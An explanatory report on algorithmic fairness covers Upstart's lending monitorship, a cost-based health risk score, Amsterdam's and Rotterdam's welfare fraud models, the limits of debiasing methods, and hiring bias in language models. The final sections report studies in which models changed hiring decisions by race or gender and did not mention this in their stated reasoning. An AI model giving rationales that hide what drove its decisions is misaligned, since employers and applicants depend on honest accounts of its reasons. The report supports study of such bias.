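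Before the tests began, Upstart changed how its model used education, according to the monitor Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). Upstart had grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores, and it switched to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also put colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial minority in a separate category and compared them with each other. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for that category, the model treated the college as 10% above average overall.

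Upstart gave the monitor data on its applicants and borrowers, and enough access to train new versions of the model's core. The monitor had to estimate applicants' race. Safeguards for confidential information made the work much slower than a company's own tests would be.

### The legal test

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act prohibit disparate treatment in lending, which generally includes using race, or a close proxy for it, as a variable in a credit model. Setting a separate threshold for each race is therefore legally risky for an American lender, even if it narrows a gap between races.

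When the monitorship began, regulators read both laws as also forbidding disparate impact, which can occur without any intent to discriminate. The test has three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disadvantage?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same need with a smaller disparity?

In court, the person suing has to prove the first and third points, and the lender has to prove the second.

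For the first step, the monitor calculated each group's disparate impact ratio against a comparison group, such as white applicants. It continued to the other steps if the ratio was below 0.9, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule, and the result was unlikely to be due to chance. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor's third report, found a ratio below 0.9 for Black applicants in data from early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022. No other group the monitor tested had a ratio below 0.9. The public version omits the exact ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information.

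The monitor deliberately did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness. Even a lender with good reason to consider creditworthiness may be able to measure it in a way that does less harm to one group.

### The search for a fairer model

The monitor assumed that Upstart could justify its model at the second step and went on to the third. It trained many versions of the model, leaving out different features and changing the hyperparameters, then compared the versions' errors and approval ratios. Its rules excluded any version that created a significant new disparity for another group.

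The monitor focused on two candidates. The first row of the table is in points on Upstart's own error measure, whose definition is confidential. The other figures are estimates for applicants from early 2021.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
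| Investors' annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both candidate models, Model 2 and Model 4, raised the approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. Under Model 4, every group's ratio was at least 0.9, which implies that this was not true under Model 2. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either model would have increased its direct revenue. The banks and investors would have borne the expected losses.

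The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so a model that disagrees with them will tend to look less profitable, and the estimates may exaggerate the losses. The monitor also found that Model 2 identified borrowers who defaulted as well as the existing model did, while Model 4 missed more of them but wrongly flagged fewer people who repaid. Model 2's extra error may therefore lie mostly in its predictions of early repayment, which matter to investors but have no bearing on whether a borrower can afford the loan.

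Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but it did not want Upstart to adopt a version of an outdated model. It instead recommended that Upstart run the same search on its current model and at future updates. If an outside audit takes longer than the time between updates, its repairs will always apply to an old model, so the vendor has to make the search part of its own process.

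### How much accuracy can a lender give up?

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how accurate a fairer model had to be. The monitor based its standard on the uncertainty in the existing model's average error. It divided the data into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so if Upstart tested the same model on similar new data, the average would land within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it put the model into use, so the monitor argued that it should also accept an alternative whose average error fell within that range. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

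Upstart compares the two models directly on the same data. Suppose the existing model's errors on the five parts are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and an alternative's are 85, 94, 105, 116 and 125. The existing model's average is 100, with a standard error of about 7. The alternative's average is 105, so it passes the monitor's test. But it did worse on every part, by an average of 5 points with a standard error of only 0.3, so it is almost certainly less accurate.

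Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether a difference exists, but the monitor wanted to know whether the difference would matter in practice. To test this, it trained a simplified version of the existing model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and the alternative did better on two of five parts of the data. However, the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose the alternative's features, which may have improved its results on the 2019 loans.

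The monitor's best argument is that under the stricter rule, which rejects a fairer model for any measurable loss in performance, a lender will rarely adopt one, however carefully it searches. A lender builds its existing model to do as well as possible on one measure of error, so a fairer model will usually do at least slightly worse on it. Some other lenders accept a fairer model if its performance drops by no more than a fixed amount, such as 5% on a standard measure of accuracy.

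Upstart replied that, unlike a traditional bank, it depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. Another weakness of the monitor's standard is that the permitted loss depends on how much testing the lender does. Upstart uses at least 15 test parts, which would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would barely pass. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, but neither number is based on the lender's business. Upstart typically adopts a new model only if it improves on the old one by at least one point, which suggests that it doesn't consider a 4.8-point loss trivial.

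The law didn't settle how well a less harmful alternative had to perform. Under the official commentary on ECOA, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, and some courts required an alternative to be "equally effective". The monitor knew of no court decision in a directly comparable case and accepted that a court could side with Upstart.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 with this dispute unresolved. Upstart had adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.9 threshold for starting a search. It had also developed a search method based on adversarial debiasing, but because of the cost, it planned to use the method against disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.8. The monitor had not checked Upstart's claim that its approach could substantially reduce disparities. The final report gives no new approval ratios,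 so the effect of these changes on Black applicants is unknown.

### Disparate impact law in December 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation that implements ECOA, has since issued a rule stating that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this is a new position after nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the proposal. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

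Courts may read the statute differently. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued the CFPB over the rule on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such case.

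The rule also leaves other laws in place. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and Congress has written the doctrine into employment law. Leung (2026), in a guide for lenders' compliance staff, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact. A lender that operates nationally therefore still has a legal reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives, but it has much less to fear from federal regulators if it doesn't.

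The changes also affect another remedy that Upstart proposed during the monitorship, a special purpose credit program, which lets a lender offer better terms to a disadvantaged group. Upstart suggested lower rates based on an applicant's census tract, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, sex or national origin to decide who qualifies for such a program. Seven federal agencies have also withdrawn 2022 guidance that encouraged these programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

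### A health algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, the insurance data that the algorithm used, and medical records that showed how ill the patients were. They also knew that the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's healthcare costs over the coming year. The algorithm's inputs did not include race.

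The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Using cost as the label caused this difference. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year, partly because they had less access to it. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared its predictions only with its label would have found little wrong.

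Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The hospital's doctors could also refer patients with lower scores, but this corrected only a small part of the disparity.

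The researchers then trained their own models on the same kinds of input with different labels, and tested them on patients not used in training. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

This repair needs only a train function and a better label, not gradients, weights or scores, and the model doesn't need the protected attribute as an input. The simplest form of Verma and colleagues' method would have repaired nothing, because the algorithm did not receive race and its individual discrimination was already zero. The training data also contained no prejudiced decisions to delete, because the costs were real.

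The researchers could not change the commercial product themselves, so they contacted its manufacturer, which *The Washington Post* identified as Optum. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the problem. Compared with white patients who had the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total. The company and the researchers then used existing data to test a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The paper does not report results from a programme that used the new score, so it does not show how many more Black patients received help.

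### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department had everything it needed to repair its Smart Check model, including the code, the training data and investigators who could check the results. It began designing the model in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job that caseworkers did at the time. An investigator could ask for an applicant's bank statements or visit their home, so a wrong flag could be distressing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of real problems.

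The model was an explainable boosting machine, whose predictions people can trace to individual features. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Anyone with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

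| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

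The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch nationals were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

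The city's data scientists repaired the model by reweighing the training data. Among applicants whose cases had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other applicants, they did the reverse. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

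The repair had side effects that the city's chosen measure didn't show. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, shown in the last row of the table, grew. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, two groups the city had not compared. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) warns that the harm from reweighing doesn't show up in overall accuracy or measures of parity, and advises checking each group's error rates before and after. It found that the harm is greatest for small groups in which the predicted outcome is more common.

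### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the repaired model on nearly 1,600 new welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation.

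The training data partly explain this. More than half of the people in them had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate the risk for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. But Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias had changed direction.

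Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. If the pilot included 800 of each and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher would be 18.3% for women. That gap of 3.3 points has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points, so there might be no real difference. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men instead, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be a poor explanation. Chance may also have contributed to the repair's apparent success if the earlier tests were similarly small.

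Some of the team wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model. But the pilot affected real applicants, and project manager Paul de Koning said the city could not be sure the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants from Deloitte.

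In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had called for the city to drop the project. They argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city has gone back to relying on its caseworkers, though its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that Smart Check treats most groups more equally than the existing process does.

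### Who held the data and who could order a change

| System | Who controlled the training data? | Who could order a change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart's lending model | Upstart | Upstart | Monitor found a fairer candidate, but Upstart did not adopt it |
| Health-risk score | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Disparity fell by 84% in a test on existing data |
| Smart Check | Amsterdam | Amsterdam | City repaired the model, tested it on new applicants and stopped |
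| Rotterdam's welfare model | Rotterdam, though journalists obtained a copy | Rotterdam | Journalists measured the bias but could not repair the model |

Rotterdam used an algorithm to score welfare recipients for possible fraud between 2017 and 2021. *Rotterdam Risk Scores* describes how journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* used freedom of information laws to get the algorithm's code, its training data and the model. This let them run the model on anonymised data about residents, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025). They found that it appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The city told them that it had never run code designed to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The journalists could have used the training data to train a fairer version, but only the city could have put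 one into use.

Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists individual records, so the journalists wrote tests for the city to run. The city sent back tables of correct and incorrect flags for each group, before and after the repair. The journalists had to trust these figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, the tables revealed the growing gap for parents, which the city had not looked for.

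Upstart and the health algorithm's manufacturer both cooperated with outsiders, but only Upstart had to trade accuracy for fairness. A health score that takes illness into account is better at finding the patients who need help, so the manufacturer could make its product both fairer and more useful. Upstart's investors want accurate predictions of repayment, and the fairer model was slightly less accurate. The monitor had no power to make Upstart accept the lower accuracy.

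## Which biases can these methods not remove?

Some biases can survive a repair even with full access to the model. Amsterdam had full control of its welfare model, yet its repair failed on new applicants. The records may not show which past decisions were wrong, or the learning algorithm may add a disparity of its own. A trained model may have discarded information needed to correct it. Fairness measures can also conflict, so meeting one violates another.

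### Records that fit two histories

In the file of 100 loan decisions, the bank approved 10 of the 50 green applicants. If only those 10 would have repaid, the bank made no mistakes about the green group, and its labels need no repair. If 30 would have repaid, as many as in the blue group, the bank wrongly turned down 20 people, and a repaired model should approve three times as many green applicants as the bank did.

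The file is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can show which case is true, and every repair has to assume one of them. Reweighing gives both groups a weighted approval rate of 40%. If the new model approves 20 green applicants, at least 10 of them will default in the first case, while in the second the model will turn down at least 10 who would have repaid.

The applicants' features help only a little in telling whether a decision was prejudiced. If the bank denied a green applicant and approved a blue one with the same income and savings, the loan officer may have been prejudiced, or may have known something the file doesn't record, such as a recent job loss. Methods that compare similar people, including those of Verma and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, treat such a pair as a sign of prejudice.

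The bank could collect evidence that its old records lack by lending to a random sample of people it would normally deny and waiting to see who repays, though it would lose money on those who default.

### Hiring data that looked repaired

Employment researchers get such evidence from audit studies, in which they send employers fictitious applications that are comparable in everything except a protected attribute. The groups are equally qualified by design, so a difference in their callback rates measures discrimination. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses a study of age discrimination in which researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

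Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these callbacks, then tried a common repair. To equalise the two age groups' callback rates in the training data, they deleted randomly chosen older applicants who had received no callback. They measured the result by subtracting the older group's false positive rate from the younger group's, so a positive number means the classifier favours younger people.

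Scored against the employers' decisions, the repaired random forest had a gap of −0.031, which suggests a slight preference for older applicants. But those decisions were themselves discriminatory, so the researchers also corrected the test labels:

1. Train a random forest to predict callbacks from age and the other features.
2. Predict each person's chance of a callback as a younger and as an older applicant. The difference estimates how much age mattered.
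3. Take a callback away from a younger applicant and give one to an older applicant, choosing people for whom age was probably decisive.
4. Repeat until the two groups have equal callback rates.

In the full file, this would change about 410 labels in each age group, or 2% of the total. The gap measured against the corrected labels was 0.042 for the random forest and 0.095 for a neural network. The paper reports the neural network's gap as a disparity of about 10%.

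The audit study shows that employers discriminated and roughly how many labels to change, but not which ones. The random forest's choice of labels is a guess, and callbacks were hard to predict. The classifiers' AUC, which measures how well they rank applicants, was only about 0.58, where chance gives 0.5. The published algorithm also gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least, which contradicts the stated aim and may be a misprint. The 10% is therefore an estimate, but the experiment does show that equal callback rates in the training data are weak evidence of a fair model.

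Training on labels corrected in the same way reduced the random forest's gap to 0.017. But the test labels came from the same procedure, which gives this repair an advantage like the one deletion had on Verma and colleagues' cleaned test sets.

Real hiring files are harder still, because applicants in different groups also differ in other ways. Sariola and colleagues simulated this by resampling the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that made callbacks more likely. On the resampled data, the neural network's gap was −0.11 with the employers' labels and 0.27 with the corrected ones.

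A repair doesn't have to identify each wrong decision if someone knows how the discrimination worked. Grabowicz and colleagues describe loan officers who set interest rates by salary, some of whom also add an amount that depends on race. If all the discrimination is additive in this way, a model can learn the amount from the race column and then average over race. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that a version of this method minimises error on fair data. But nobody can confirm that assumption from the bank's file, because the extra amount might reflect prejudice or a difference in risk that nobody recorded.

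### When the algorithm causes the disparity

Deleting or reweighing examples may achieve little if the learning algorithm is responsible for the gap. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, divide responsibility between the algorithm and the data. Their Extended Shapley value treats the algorithm as one more contributor alongside the n training examples:

algorithm's value = (1 / (n + 1)) × Σ [V_A(S) − V_B(S)] / C(n, |S|)

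V_A(S) is the score of a model that the algorithm trains on a subset S of the data, and V_B(S) is the score of a baseline algorithm on the same subset. As in Data Shapley, each subset size gets equal weight. The rest of the credit or blame goes to the training examples.

Yona and colleagues applied this to a logistic regression that classified faces as male or female. They trained it on 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed black people, and tested it on 800 photographs from a more balanced collection. The classifier was 94% accurate overall, but 22.9 points more accurate for white men than for black women. The method attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data.

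The baseline was a hypothetical algorithm that is equally accurate for every group, whatever its training data. A coin toss is one example, because it is right half the time for every group. Yona and colleagues instead suggest a classifier that always gives the same answer, but one that always answered "male" would be 100% accurate for men and 0% accurate for women.

With this baseline, the algorithm's share of the gap is its average gap over training sets of every size, and the data's share is the gap on the full set minus that average. If the gap stayed at 20 points from ten photographs to a thousand, this method would attribute all of it to the algorithm, even if a balanced set of photographs would have closed it. The experiment did not test a balanced set, because every subset came from the same unbalanced 1,000 photographs.

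Some of the effects that make up the data's small total also cancel each other out. Photographs of men tended to widen the gap, while those of black women narrowed it the most, so adding more photographs of black women might have helped considerably. The "algorithm" also included a network that other researchers had trained on more than 200,000 faces, and any bias from those faces is attributed to the algorithm rather than to the data.

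We can therefore infer little from the 22.1-point figure about how much bias algorithms cause in general. Under the same averaging, a random forest did better than logistic regression at predicting ovarian cancer, although it was less accurate when both used all the data (69.0% against 71.9%).

With only train and predict, a bank can test which changes reduce the gap between groups, which is more useful than deciding whether the data or the algorithm is responsible for it. The bank can train the same algorithm on better-balanced data, and a different algorithm on the original data. If the gap falls from 20 points to 8 with the new data and to 12 with the new algorithm, both changes help. If only the new algorithm helps, the bank may have to stop using the closed train function.

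### Information that the model discarded

Post-processing, as Hardt and colleagues define it, uses only the model's output and the person's group. If the output leaves out something useful about the person, post-processing can't restore it.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, construct an extreme case. Here it is with 1,000 invented borrowers, half of whom repaid:

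| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 450 | 50 |
| Green | 50 | 450 |
| Had a steady job | 400 | 100 |

In both the blue and green groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters had a steady job.

The most accurate classifier approves everyone who is blue and denies everyone who is green. It makes 100 mistakes and ignores jobs, because group is the better predictor whenever the two disagree. The bank then corrects these decisions to satisfy equalized odds. The classifier gives everyone in a group the same output, so the correction can't separate repayers from defaulters within a group. It can only approve people at random, at the same rate in both groups, which gives 500 mistakes on average. Approving everyone with a steady job would also have satisfied equalized odds, with 200 mistakes.

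In the general version, predicting from group is wrong for a share ε of people, and predicting from the other feature is wrong for a share 2ε. For any ε between 0 and 1/4, the best fair classifier has an error rate of at most 2ε, while the corrected classifier has an error rate of at least 0.5. If ε is 0.01, these bounds are 2% and 50%.

Accurate scores would solve the problem in this example. A model that returned the true probabilities would score blue applicants at 97% if they have a steady job and 69% if they don't, and green applicants at 31% and 3%. The bank could then approve exactly the applicants with a steady job by setting the threshold at 80% for blue applicants and 20% for green ones.

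Scores don't help if the model that produced them was too simple. A model limited to one feature will use group, so its scores will contain no information about jobs. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing fairness approximately during training, then correcting the outputs on separate data. A customer with only a predict function can't enforce fairness during training.

### How post-processing performs on real data

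In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found no sign of this problem on six real datasets. They trained 11,000 models using four standard algorithms, alone and with five fairness methods, including the reductions method and its grid search version.

To compare models on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt used a step called unprocessing. It takes any model, including one trained to be fair, and picks the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy without regard to fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. For each dataset, they chose the model with the best result and then set new thresholds to meet a range of limits on the equalized odds gap. At every limit, this model matched or beat all the others. The reductions method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

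"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" suggests that Woodworth and colleagues' examples of post-processing performing poorly didn't arise in its experiments because methods such as gradient boosting produce scores close to the best possible for tabular data. It also argues that many earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing. Researchers often required it to close the gap in error rates between groups completely while other methods closed it only partly, or they compared methods that started from models of different quality.

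Hardt helped invent the method under test, but the study tested enough models to provide strong evidence for large tables of data. The evidence is weaker for text and images, which the study didn't include. The datasets had at least 49,000 rows, and a bank with fewer would choose its thresholds less reliably, as some of the failures in Narla's eight evaluations show. Cruz and Hardt could also pick the best of 1,000 models per dataset, whereas a customer has to take whatever the vendor supplies. Discarded information therefore remains a serious risk if the vendor returns only decisions.

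### Measures that cannot all hold

Suppose 30 of the 50 blue applicants would repay, but only 10 of the 50 green applicants would. A classifier approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds.

| Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approval rate | Approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 24 of 30 | 4 of 20 | 56% | 86% |
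| Green | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 32% | 50% |

The classifier fails demographic parity by 24 points. It also fails predictive parity, which requires that approved applicants be equally likely to repay in both groups. The bank could achieve predictive parity by approving only about 3% of green defaulters, but it would then violate equalized odds. If it raised the green approval rate to 56% to reach demographic parity, it would have to approve 28 green applicants, at least 18 of whom would default.

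The conflict follows from a formula:

share of approved applicants who repay = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, and predictive parity if the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. A classifier that approves some repayers and some defaulters in each group can satisfy both only if the groups have the same base rate, the share of members who would repay. Retraining doesn't change this arithmetic, and neither does full access to the model. A perfect classifier would satisfy both criteria, but if the base rates differed by 40 points, so would its approval rates.

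In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) credit the general result to Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017). But they argue that base rates aren't always fixed, because people respond to the consequences of being classified. In their mathematical model, an institution first randomises some decisions to equalise error rates. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both groups behave the same way. This makes the base rates equal, so equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold.

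The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for members of different groups. A lender might have to offer one race better terms than another, which would be legally risky in the United States. Penn and Patty want to make this trade-off explicit, but they don't recommend the remedy. They also identify circumstances in which equal consequences are compatible with both measures.

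The conflict also depends on whether the recorded base rates are right. If 30 green applicants would in fact have repaid, the groups have the same base rate and one classifier can satisfy all three measures. The bank's 100 decisions can't show whether this is so.

### Editing a model from the inside

Access to a model's internals can help correct an unwanted association the model has learned when changing its outputs isn't enough, but it can't reveal which loan officers were prejudiced or make incompatible measures agree. In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) compared edits to a trained network's parameters with corrections to its outputs, known as post-processing. Their simplest edit multiplies every parameter by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times, and keeps the most accurate version whose bias is below a limit.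 They tested several edits on three fairness datasets and a collection of celebrity faces, and found the edits much more effective than post-processing for adapting a large pre-trained model.

A customer using a language model can also give it a written instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared four such instructions with internal edits in a hiring test, using résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. In a simple version of the test, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates below about 2 percentage points. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of black or female candidates. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11.

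In one test of commercial models, asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning also didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when race or gender changed, and never mentioned either as a reason.

The internal edit works on activations, the values that a model computes as it reads:

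1. Run the model on invented cases about people of two races and average the activations for each race.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the races.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
4. As the model reads a real résumé, move every activation to the midpoint, leaving all other directions unchanged.

If the averages lie at 2 and 6 along the race direction, the edit moves every activation to 4 along that direction. The same kind of edit is made for gender, and both apply at every layer and to every token. In the four open models tested, the edit reduced every gap to under 2.5 points, and most to under 1. It also reduced gaps when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which would remain if a customer only deleted names.

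The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The bias tests covered only two races and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. They also compared otherwise identical candidates, so they don't show whether the edit would close a gap between real groups of applicants with different qualifications. Customers of a closed model can't make the edit because it requires access to the model's activations.

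### Newer language models

Hiring biases have changed between generations of language models, so a correction designed for one model may be wrong for its successor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical candidates with typically black or white names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender.

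A small overall gap can hide many individual differences. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers for 3,643 of the pairs, or 15%, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points. Some answers might also have differed between two names typical of the same race, so the 15% may not all be racial discrimination.

Prompts don't reliably remove bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found that a fairness instruction did not remove a preference for women, which depended on candidates' names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models and found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, though the effect varied by model. Reading the rationale may not reveal the bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected biases that the models didn't mention, including 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21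 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities.

Open models let researchers investigate where such biases come from. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models that had been through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and social norms, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

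Wang and colleagues then compared ten models before and after post-training. Post-training made the advantages for women and black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. However, the earlier versions also barely responded to qualifications, so their demographic effects may have been small partly because they did the task poorly.

The researchers could also read the post-training data for one family of models, Olmo 3. In the safety examples, content that advocated equality for disabled people was 34% less common than similar content about gender and 40% less common than content about race. This could explain why post-training didn't help disabled candidates, but the researchers didn't retrain the model on more balanced examples to test this. A customer who can only query the finished model could measure the penalty but couldn't trace it to a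 stage of training.
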